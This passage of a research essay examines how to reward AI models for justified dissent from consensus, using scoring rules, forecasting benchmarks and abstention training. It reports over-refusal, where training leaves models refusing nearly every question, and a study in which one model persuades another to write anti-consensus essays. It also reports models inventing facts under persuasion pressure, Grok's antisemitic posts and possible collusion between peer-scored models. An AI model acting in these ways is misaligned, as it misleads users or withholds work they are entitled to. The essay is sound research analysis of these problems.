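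The most persuasive strategy was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. But it lowered accuracy in the most persuasive models. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this strategy, compared with 78% under the others. The model also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, so a typical conversation contained roughly ten inaccurate claims rather than about two.

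Rewarding persuasion had a similar but smaller effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. In two open-weight Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The reward model was trained only on changes in opinion, so it penalized false claims only when they made a reply less convincing. The researchers estimated that with the most persuasive settings combined, almost 30% of claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

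The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. One model that was explicitly told to use fabricated information made less accurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no measurable benefit once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. More likely, a model under pressure to supply many facts runs out of accurate ones. If so, a developer could penalize false claims without making a model much worse at defending true positions. This is consistent with the results when GPT-4o was instructed to be accurate while arguing against conspiracy theories.

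The trade-off may also be weaker in newer models. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and 95.7% of them passed the accuracy test, though this result comes from a single model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found no evidence that asking for information made models more persuasive overall than a plain prompt, so the strategy that lowered accuracy most in 2025 may no longer make models much more persuasive.

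### Which views will a model argue against?

A model can also decline to argue a side. Refusals would be a useful safeguard if the model refused to attack the best-supported views and agreed to attack the doubtful ones. Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, tested six extremely well-supported views. One model posed as a user and pressed another over five turns to write a persuasive essay against the scientific or historical consensus. Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20 each played both roles, and the study ran every pairing ten times per topic.

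| Thesis of the essay | Conversations that produced it, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Evolution is false | 53 |
| The Earth is flat | 49 |
| Humans are not causing climate change | 31 |
| Racial groups differ in innate cognitive ability | 11 |
| Vaccines are unsafe | 10 |
| The Holocaust did not happen | 1 |

The models wrote the essay in 6% of first replies, but in about 29% of conversations by the end. Opus 4.7 wrote it most often, in 51% of its conversations, followed by Qwen at 24% and Grok at 11%.

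Some of the low numbers overstate the writers' resistance, because the model playing the user sometimes wouldn't make the request. In its opening messages, Qwen never asked for Holocaust denial and asked for the essay on race only 13 times out of 30. But Grok always asked and Opus usually did, and none of the 60 conversations in which they played the user produced an essay denying the Holocaust, so the writers did refuse on that topic.

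The models argued for a flat Earth about five times as often as they argued against vaccines, even though the evidence that the Earth is round is at least as strong as the evidence that vaccines are safe. They seem to have refused based on how harmful or offensive the essay would be, rather than how badly it conflicted with the evidence. That policy is sensible for preventing harm, but it means that a model's willingness to argue a position is very weak evidence that the position has any support.

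The study measured refusals rather than beliefs. An essay counted as compliance even if the model presented it as fiction or added a disclaimer, and in several climate essays Opus 4.7 insisted on keeping a note that the text was one-sided advocacy. Nogueira and colleagues didn't check the essays' individual claims, so their results can't show how many of the arguments the models made up.

### Does a skeptical model stay accurate?

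A developer might want a generally skeptical model instead of one that argues an assigned side. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tried this by steering Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B with existing directions for roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate. The models answered philosophical questions on which the user had stated an opinion.

On the team's main measure, steering with the three roles achieved an average of 68% of the reduction in sycophancy that a purpose-built direction achieved in Gemma, and 98% in Qwen. But adding random directions of the same size also made Qwen less sycophantic on average, which makes its result less impressive. A role's name did not reliably predict its effect. Steering toward a role called Contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen the researchers had to steer away from it to reduce sycophancy.

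Kelkar and colleagues then tested whether the steered Qwen contradicted true claims as well, using eight true and eight false ones. Under Skeptic and Judge, it gave the correct fact all 16 times, as it did without steering. Three of the replies under Devil's Advocate were too unclear to classify as correct or incorrect.

This is encouraging but very weak evidence. A model that wrongly contradicted one true claim in seven would still get all eight right about 29% of the time. Steering toward disagreement in Buchan's experiments reduced agreement with true hard facts by about one in seven, so the two results don't conflict. Also, the AI reviewer that graded the replies afterward knew which role had produced each one and checked only for the correct fact, so it could pass a reply that opened with unnecessary disagreement.

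The claims Kelkar and colleagues used were also about ordinary facts, such as whether water is a chemical element. A test of whether skepticism produces grounded dissent would need to mix true claims that most people reject with true claims that most people accept, then check whether a skeptical prompt improves answers about the first group without worsening answers about the second. Few direct tests exist. Buchan's experiments with common misconceptions come close, but the results aren't promising, since steering reduced agreement with the false beliefs only slightly more than agreement with the corresponding truths.

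### Grok and "well substantiated" claims

The most prominent use of a contrarian instruction that also required evidence ended badly, but it is hard to say what part the instruction played. On the evening of July 6, 2025, xAI added several lines to the published system prompt of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. According to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* (2025), these included instructions to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, "as long as they are well substantiated."

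On July 8 Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI suspended Grok's replies that evening. The next day Elon Musk, xAI's owner, wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

xAI gave a fuller explanation on July 11, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. The company blamed a change to code upstream of the model, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, which had brought back outdated instructions for 16 hours. It singled out three of them. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The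 line about well-substantiated claims was not among the three. If xAI is right, Grok's contrarianism was to a large extent sycophancy: it defied public opinion while going along with the extremists it was talking to.

The timing fits this account to some extent, since the line about substantiated claims had been public for about 31 hours before the code change. But outsiders can't check the account properly. xAI says it identified the three instructions through experiments, but Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the sentence about offending people doesn't appear in the history of Grok's published prompts. So nobody outside the company can rerun Grok with and without each line. Others suspected the new lines. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, told Czopek that increasing political incorrectness will produce "a flood of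 politically incorrect posts."

xAI's own conduct points both ways. It removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3 after the posts, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, but the prompt for the newer Grok 4 included it. With several instructions and the code all changing within two days, and no comparison that changed only one of them, the case can't show that this line caused the posts. It can't clear the line either.

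In the nearest thing to a controlled test, *New York Times* reporters applied xAI's past prompts to Grok and asked it 41 political questions. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third. This is good evidence that prompts change Grok's opinions. But the reporters compared whole prompts rather than single lines, and most of the questions had no correct answer to measure accuracy against.

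When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with its May prompt declined to answer without neutral statistics. With the July 6 prompt, it replied that "data and analysis" suggested the left had been associated with more violent incidents, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The quoted reply doesn't identify the data or analysis. A model can answer this way and still satisfy the wording of an instruction to substantiate its claims, but the reader has nothing to check.

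The condition that claims be substantiated didn't prevent the antisemitic posts, whatever caused them. Nothing in the posts was substantiated, so a model that followed the condition would not have written them. The condition was just one instruction in the prompt, competing with others and with what users wanted, and no separate step appears to have checked Grok's claims before it posted them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI later tightened the wording to require "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims." This standard is clearer, and a list of surnames would not meet it, but Grok still decides whether its own claims do.

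People do no better than models at keeping contrarian claims true when nobody enforces that condition. In June 2025 Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true," which he planned to use in training Grok. According to Czopek, the replies included claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

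## What scoring rule pays for dissent only when the model has reason to dissent?

Instructing a model to dissent only with good evidence does little unless a scoring rule lowers its reward for unjustified dissent. The most suitable rule scores the model's stated probability once the answer is known, then subtracts the score that the consensus would have received. A model that repeats the consensus therefore scores zero, and it gains by departing from the consensus only if its own probabilities are more accurate on average. Among simpler rules, scoring accuracy alone rewards guessing, and a bonus for dissent can reward a model for asserting claims to which it assigns a probability below 50%.

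### When to answer and when to abstain

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer, takes away *L* points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for "I don't know." A model that has a probability *p* of being right expects to earn

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

from answering. This is more than 0 when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. If there is no penalty, the threshold is zero, and even a wild guess is better than abstaining.

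Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this is one reason models keep confabulating. They prove that if a grader gives 1 to right answers and 0 to everything else, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, only one gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so these tests can favor guessing even if nobody trains on them.

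On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, because it abstained on most of the questions it didn't get right. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, but a penalty of a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

Penalties for errors are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. The right penalty varies, since a wrong capacity limit for an elevator is worse than a wrong expansion of an acronym, and a model can't adjust to an unstated penalty. The grader can instead offer credit for abstaining. Giving 75% credit for "I don't know" and none for an error creates the same incentives as a penalty of 3.

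The team tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the question stated a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score under that penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. So the models could be more careful when they knew errors would be penalized. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

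The researchers also tried a simple remedy for confabulation, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. This prevented many errors but lowered GPT-5's score under ordinary accuracy scoring from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30.

This rule treats popular and unpopular answers alike, which is mostly good. A model that thinks the unpopular answer is 80% likely to be right should give it when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 3, and abstain when the penalty is 9. But users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge.

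### Why a bonus for dissent backfires

Correct dissent is rarer and often more useful than correct agreement, so a developer might want to reward it more. Suppose the penalty is 1, and a model gives the popular answer a 50% chance of being right and an unpopular one 35%. The table shows the model's expected score for each answer under four rules. Abstaining always scores 0.

| Rule | Popular answer (50% likely) | Unpopular answer (35% likely) |
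|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | −0.30 |
| Bonus of 1 for a correct unpopular answer | 0 | +0.05 |
| Bonus of 1 for any unpopular answer | 0 | +0.70 |
| Double reward and double penalty for unpopular answers | 0 | −0.60 |

With a bonus for correct dissent, the unpopular answer scores 2 points if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. At a 0.35 probability of being right, its expected score is 0.35 × 2 − 0.65 × 1 = 0.05, so the model asserts the answer to which it assigns a lower probability. The bonus lowers the probability needed to assert an unpopular answer from one half to one third and leaves the threshold for popular answers unchanged.

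A bonus for all dissent, correct or not, is much worse. The bonus cancels the penalty for a wrong answer, so a dissenting answer scores zero even when the model assigns it no chance of being correct. If the grader might mistake that answer for a correct one, the expected score for making something up is positive.

A developer who wants dissent to count for more can instead raise both the reward and the penalty for unpopular answers, as in the last row. This doesn't change the model's best choice as long as the basic penalty is at least 1. The threshold is then at least 50%, so at most one answer can be likely enough to have a positive expected score. Doubling the reward and penalty for an answer doubles its expected score without changing the sign.

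### Scoring a stated probability

Dissent often concerns how certain a claim is. If most experts are 95% sure of something and a model is only 60% sure, the model disagrees with them in an important way. But under a penalty of 1 it would give the experts' answer, and under a penalty of 3 it would say "I don't know." In both cases, the user wouldn't learn that the experts may be overconfident.

The grader can find this out by asking for a probability and paying for it with a *proper scoring rule*, a payment whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports what they really believe. The logarithmic rule is one example. If the model reports a probability *r* that a claim is true, it receives ln *r* if the claim turns out to be true and ln(1 − *r*) if it turns out to be false. A model that believes the claim with probability *p* expects

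*p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*)

The slope of this expression with respect to *r* is *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which is zero only at *r* = *p*. The expression has its maximum there, so the model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes.

To reward the model for improving on the consensus, the grader subtracts the score that the consensus probability *c* would have received. The payment becomes ln(*r*/*c*) if the claim is true and ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *c*)) if it is false. Suppose the consensus is 95% and the model reports 60%. It loses 0.46 if the claim is true, but gains 2.08 if it is false. Whether this is a good bet depends on what the model believes:

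| Model believes | Model reports | Expected score relative to a 95% consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | +0.56 |
| 60% | 95% | 0 |
| 60% | 10% | −0.19 |
| 95% | 60% | −0.33 |
| 95% | 95% | 0 |

A model with real doubts scores highest when it reports them accurately. Its score drops by 0.56 if it hides them and repeats the consensus, and by more if it exaggerates them. A model without doubts also lowers its score by pretending to have them.

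These are the scores the model expects given its own beliefs, which may be wrong. If a model sincerely gives 60% to many claims of which 95% are true, it will lose 0.33 on average, just as if it had been pretending, so the rule doesn't have to distinguish sincere error from pretense.

Subtracting the consensus score doesn't change which probability the model should report, because that score depends on the consensus and the outcome, and the model controls neither. But under the plain logarithmic rule, a model that repeats a good consensus gets a good score without having contributed anything, while under the relative rule it gets zero.

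The subtraction does matter when the model can abstain for a score of 0. Plain logarithmic scores are never above zero, so a model scored this way would abstain unless it was certain. Under the relative rule, it has a reason to answer whenever its belief differs from the consensus.

In some kinds of training, the subtraction has no effect at all. A common reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, has a model answer the same question several times and rewards each answer for how far its score is above the group's average. The consensus score is the same for every answer in the group, so it cancels. (Where nothing cancels it, the subtraction can make learning less noisy, as *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) explains for trading programs that earn a reward relative to the market's return.)

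GRPO normally also divides the centered scores by their standard deviation, and *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make a proper scoring rule improper. The standard deviation depends on the outcome, so dividing by it gives some outcomes too much weight. By the paper's formula, if a model's answers cluster closely around an honest 60%, the division pulls them toward about 69%. In the paper's experiments, the division made the models' probabilities too extreme but hardly changed how often they picked the right outcome, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

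The logarithmic rule has a practical drawback, which is that a model that reports 0% for something that then happens loses an infinite amount. Developers can set a floor on the probabilities, although the rule is then no longer exactly proper, or use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, define an "Alpha Score" as the consensus's Brier score minus the model's. If claims of a certain kind are true with frequency *q*, the expected Alpha Score is

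(*c* − *q*)² − (*r* − *q*)²

so a model gains by disagreeing exactly when its probability is closer to the true frequency than the consensus is. In the example above, honest dissent would earn (0.95 − 0.60)², or about 0.12.

As with an answer key, none of these scores depends on the model's reasons, so a developer still needs to check the model's evidence separately.

### Hanson's market scoring rule

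This kind of payment comes from economics. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a market with a current probability that anyone may change. Whoever changes it receives the score of the new probability minus the score of the old one. Traders always get zero if they leave the probability alone, and they expect a profit if they move it to what they believe.

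Suppose the current probability of a claim is 95%. One model moves it to 60%, and another, which has found more evidence, moves it to 30%. If the claim proves false, the models gain 2.08 and 0.56 respectively. If it proves true, they lose 0.46 and 0.69. Each model is scored on how much it improves the previous estimate, so a third model that repeats the 30% gets nothing. This is useful if a developer runs many copies of a model, because scoring every copy against the original consensus would reward them all for the same discovery.

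The arrangement also limits how much the sponsor pays. The intermediate scores cancel in the sum of the payments, so the total is the final probability's score minus the initial probability's score, however many forecasters took part.

Hanson's result assumes that forecasters care only about their expected payment. This may not be true of people, who may dislike risk, but it describes the objective of reinforcement learning quite well. A bigger concern is that honesty is guaranteed to be best only for a forecaster who moves once. A forecaster who can move again later might first mislead the others, then profit from correcting the price.

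### Do models beat the market?

Prediction markets are a good test of these ideas because they put a number on the consensus and their questions eventually get answers. On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 55 cents suggests that traders collectively think the event is about 55% likely. So far, models have mostly not outperformed the most active markets, although recent models come close.

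*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on forecasting 230 Polymarket events from spring 2026, using only news published before each forecast. All 12 did worse than the market. The best model had a Brier score of 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market (lower is better, and scores can reach 2 on questions with several options).

The *AlphaBet* experiments used the same events and reported the relative logarithmic score described above, on which a model that copies the market price scores 0. GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, averaged −0.73 before training. After Ye and colleagues trained it to search for news and report probabilities, with Brier scores as the main reward, it averaged −0.40. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models they tried, averaged −0.36.

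However, the models did not have access to the market price, so they couldn't determine whether or by how much their forecasts differed from it. The results therefore measure how well the models forecast on their own and are weaker evidence of whether they can identify when to dissent.

More recent models do better. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered questions as of July 1, 2026, 54 of which had a matching Polymarket price. All eight did worse than the market without access to news. With access, six came close to it, and the best three scored slightly higher.

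Fifty-four questions are far too few to establish a small advantage. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that if a model typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points, it takes about 350 resolved questions to reliably detect an Alpha Score of 0.02. That score is close to the maximum for such a model, because even if its probabilities were exactly right every time, a 15-point difference would give an expected score of 0.15², or 0.0225. Detecting a score of 0.01 would take about 1,400 questions, so a developer can't judge a model's dissent from a handful of famous successes.

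Wang and colleagues also examined the models' errors and found that when the public consensus was mistaken, news searches mostly returned that consensus. Before one film opened, for instance, the published box-office forecasts the models relied on were too high. The models found a few dissenting forecasts but treated them as remote possibilities. This may have been reasonable given what they had read, since most lone dissenters are wrong. But it means that better access to information won't automatically produce better dissent.

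A model's forecasts can be less accurate than the market's and still add information. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested a forecasting system on heavily traded markets, where it had a Brier score of 0.126 against the market's 0.111. (These scores count only one of each question's two possible outcomes, so they aren't comparable with those in *Forecast-Dojo*.) A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106, which was better than either. As a rough guide, if the market is at 95% and such a system independently forecasts 60%, the best estimate would be about 83%.

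A model that sees the consensus should often move only part of the way toward its own first estimate. A relative scoring rule encourages this because it rewards the accuracy of the final probability, not its distance from the consensus. Some evidence suggests that models can use a market price this way. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), which studied markets on what company executives would say in earnings calls, found that models were better calibrated when they received the market price and had to revise it than with standard prompts.

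### When nobody learns the answer

All of these rules require that someone eventually learns the answer. They work for elections, product launches, and claims that a later experiment will test. They don't work for many historical and philosophical questions, or for scientific questions that nobody will settle before the developer has to train the model.

Scoring the model against the current consensus, such as a market price, would not reward dissent, because the model would score highest by predicting that price. *AIA Forecaster* scored forecasts this way on 1,750 markets that were still open, as a quick check on whether searching the web helped. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe the choice between rewards based on outcomes and rewards based on market prices as trading variance for bias. A price is available immediately and is less subject to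 luck, but it includes the market's mistakes.

*Peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, scores reports against other reports without simply rewarding agreement. The grader uses each participant's report to calculate how likely another participant is to report the same thing, then scores that prediction with a proper scoring rule.

For example, suppose two models separately search for evidence against widely held claims, one in five of which is false. A search finds apparent evidence against a claim half the time if the claim is false and a tenth of the time if it is true. By Bayes' rule, a model that finds such evidence should put the probability that the other model also finds some at 32%. A model that finds none should put that probability at 15%. The grader therefore assigns a model a prediction of 32% if it reports evidence and 15%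 if it reports none. It then applies the logarithmic scoring rule to that prediction, based on whether the other model reports evidence.

A model that has found evidence has an expected score of −0.63 if it reports the evidence and −0.72 if it hides it, so it does better by reporting it, even though the other model will probably report none. A simple reward for agreement would have taught it to stay silent. A model that has found no evidence also does better by reporting none, with an expected score of −0.42, than by inventing some, with an expected score of −0.50.

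This result depends on several strong assumptions. The grader has to know the probabilities in the example, or at least how one model's report helps predict the other's. Related methods, such as the surprisingly popular rule, avoid this requirement by also asking participants to predict what others will answer. Each model must also expect the other to be honest. If both models always report that they have found nothing, each scores −0.16 every time, compared with an average of about −0.46 for honest reporting. Two models that train together could therefore learn to endorse every popular claim without looking for evidence. In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a version that reduces this problem by subtracting the agreement expected between reports on unrelated questions, so that giving the same answer to everything scores zero.

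Peer prediction assumes that participants make their mistakes independently, which is its least realistic assumption for language models. Different models learn from much of the same text, and copies of one model have the same training, so they may share a misconception or invent the same plausible study. Peer prediction would then treat the shared confabulation as corroboration and reward both models.

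## Does training a model to abstain work, and what does it do to correct minority answers?

Training a model to abstain can remove many wrong answers while losing a modest number of right ones, but it sometimes teaches the model to refuse nearly everything or to ignore how sure the user wants it to be. Even when the training works, the model withholds any answer below its confidence threshold. These can include correct minority answers, meaning true answers that most people reject, because a careful model will often be unsure of them. A model that always answers and reports its confidence can still give these answers. However, the main experiments with both methods don't separate out the questions whose popular answer is false.

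### Rewarding "I don't know"

Ordinary reinforcement learning on factual questions gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer, so models soon stop saying it. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, instead gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile when the model is more than 50% sure. They trained two small open-weight models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B when it could read retrieved documents:

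| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| 1 for right, −1 for anything else | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| 1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Compared with the two-value reward, the three-value reward lowered the model's share of right answers by about 8 points and its share of wrong answers by 29 points. On CRAG, the trained model answered 56.6% of questions correctly, up from 48.8% before training, and its wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. Without retrieved documents, the gain came entirely from abstaining, and average accuracy fell slightly in Llama and by about 4 points in Qwen2.5-7B.

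The model seems to have learned roughly which questions it can't answer. It abstained on 84.5% of a set of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, while the model trained with the two-value reward got nearly all of them wrong.

The effect of abstention training on a true but unpopular answer depends on how often the model already gives that answer. GRPO scores each reply relative to a group of replies to the same question, so a correct reply scores higher than the abstentions and becomes more likely. If the group contains only errors and abstentions, training favors abstaining. With eight replies per group and the true answer in the answer key, a true answer that the model gives 20% of the time will appear in 83% of groups, so training will usually promote it. If the model gives it only 2% of the time, it will appear in 15% of groups, and the model will mostly learn to replace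 the popular error with "I don't know."

That is still better than asserting the error. But a deployed model has no answer key, so it has to rely on its own confidence. If it gives a correct minority answer a 40% chance of being right, the three-value reward has trained it to abstain.

A higher reward for abstaining leads to even fewer right answers. When Wei and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.5, the share of right answers on CRAG fell from 56.6% to about 50%, while errors fell only slightly further.

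The right reward also differs between models. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (*Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, 2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions with several rewards for abstaining. With a reward of 0, as in TruthRL, Qwen3-4B abstained on 16% of questions and Granite-2B on 78%. With a reward of 0.3, the figures were 41% and 100%. The test had only about 100 questions, but a difference this large between the models is unlikely to be due to chance.

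### When refusing everything looks like progress

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 40% of its training questions and 10% of the time on the rest. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering everything scores −0.16 on average, answering only the questions it is good at scores 0.32, and answering nothing scores 0. If the model learns to refuse every question, its average reward climbs from −0.16 to 0, and a developer who sees this might think that training is going well.

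Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a model can get stuck there. Let *a* be the probability that the model answers a question, and *v* the log odds of answering, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). For a single question, training changes *v* at the rate

*a*(1 − *a*) × [*m* − *β*(*v* − *v*₀)]

Here *m* is the expected score from answering. The other term comes from the usual penalty, with strength *β*, for drifting away from the original model, which had log odds *v*₀. Developers rely on this penalty to pull a model back when training goes too far.

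The factor *a*(1 − *a*) multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times. The reward for good answers and the pull toward the model's old behavior are therefore both about 2,500 times weaker once it has almost stopped answering. Roughly speaking, a model that almost never answers has little chance to learn that answering is rewarded.

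For a question the model is good at, *m* is positive, so the formula alone would make the model answer more often. But the same parameters control the decision to answer on many questions, so losses on the hard ones lower the probability of answering all of them. By the time the model has stopped answering the hard questions, it may have stopped answering the easy ones too.

Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B by training it on a mix of trivia questions where answering every one would lose points. On 500 questions that the model could answer well, the median probability that it would answer fell from nearly 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy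 ones.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast. It started answering again after more than 6,000 steps, but many developers would have stopped training by then. At the end, it still answered only 65% of these questions on average.

The researchers chose the mixture of questions in these experiments to make collapse likely, and the model's first word had to be either a signal to answer or a refusal. They haven't tested refusals that a model phrases freely. But others have seen similar failures without looking for them. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, the model should abstain only when it has less than a 5% chance of being right, but it refused 99.9% of questions. A model that had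 first learned to search by imitating a stronger model did not collapse, even with much larger rewards for abstaining.

Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL didn't collapse because retrieved documents or careful selection of questions probably meant that answering gained points on average. This fits the results of Jha and colleagues. Before training, Granite got 47% of the medical questions right and Qwen got 68%, so with a penalty of 1, answering everything would have lost points for Granite and gained them for Qwen. But this doesn't fully explain TruthRL's results. Without retrieval, Qwen2.5-7B got only about 35% of CRAG right even after training to answer everything, so answering everything would have lost points. Under the three-value reward, it still answered about a third of the questions. Freely phrased refusals may make collapse less likely, though nobody has shown this.

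Zhang and colleagues avoided collapse by setting the reward for abstaining separately for each question, making it higher where an earlier version of the model had usually failed. They also adjusted the reward during training if the model abstained too often or too rarely. With the best setting, 66% of the answers the model gave were right, up from 56%, while the share of all questions it got right fell by only about 2 percentage points.

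This repair can discourage correct dissent. If a model usually repeats a misconception, its success rate on that question is low, so the method gives it a large reward for abstaining. This reduces the model's incentive to search for the unpopular true answer on the questions where it most needs to. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method may encourage refusals on topics that models know less about, such as minority cultures.

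### How training can erase the user's confidence target

Under the three-value reward, the threshold is always 50%. Kalai and colleagues wanted to include the penalty in the question instead, so that a user could ask for more or less caution. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model this way. Each training question included an instruction to answer only if the model was more than *p* sure, with *p* drawn at random, and a wrong answer lost *p*/(1 − *p*) points. The model's rates of refusal and error hardly changed with *p*.

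*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, the same step that Ye and colleagues found distorts stated probabilities. The result of this division, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages a reply.

Suppose the replies to a question have only two kinds of outcome, such as abstentions and errors, and a fraction *ρ* of them get the higher reward. Let *d* be the gap between the two rewards. The better replies are (1 − *ρ*)*d* above the average, the worse ones are *ρd* below it, and the standard deviation is *d*√(*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)). Dividing cancels *d*, leaving advantages of

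√((1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*) and −√(*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*))

But *d* was the only thing that depended on the user's target. For example, if two of eight replies abstain and six are wrong, the advantages are:

| Target | Penalty for an error | With division (abstain / wrong) | Without division (abstain / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 90% | 9 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +6.75 / −2.25 |

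With division, the model gets the same training signal whether the user's target is 50% or 90%. The target also makes no difference in a group that has only right and wrong answers, and a group whose replies all get the same reward provides no training signal. The target affects the advantages only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In the experiments, such groups were rare and became rarer as training went on.

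Che and colleagues found a related problem. When a model answers so rarely that a group contains at most one answer, division makes every penalty act like a penalty of 1. A developer who set a penalty of 4.5 to get a threshold of about 82% would then be training toward a threshold of 50%.

The fix is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. But then the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, so questions with high targets dominate training and make it unstable. He and colleagues multiplied all the rewards for a question by (1 − *p*)^*b*, which shrinks the large penalties without changing when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. They raised *b* gradually from 0 to 1, so that rewards differed strongly between targets early in training and were more stable later. When they kept *b* at 1, the target again had no effect on the model's behavior.

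The RLEC method worked on Qwen3-4B. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate on eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Changing the target had little effect on models trained with TruthRL's reward or the earlier method.

An accuracy of 81% is still well short of the 90% target set in the prompt. The shortfall was largest on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, where the model knew fewer than 5% of the answers, its accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the target, about the same as with ordinary training. So the model learned to respond to the target but remained badly overconfident about obscure facts.

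An adjustable confidence target helps somewhat with minority answers. A researcher looking for neglected ideas could set it at 30%, and a well-calibrated model would then offer an unpopular answer that it considers 40% likely. But the researcher would learn only that the model was more than 30% sure, and couldn't tell this answer from one it considered almost certain.

### Answering every question with a confidence

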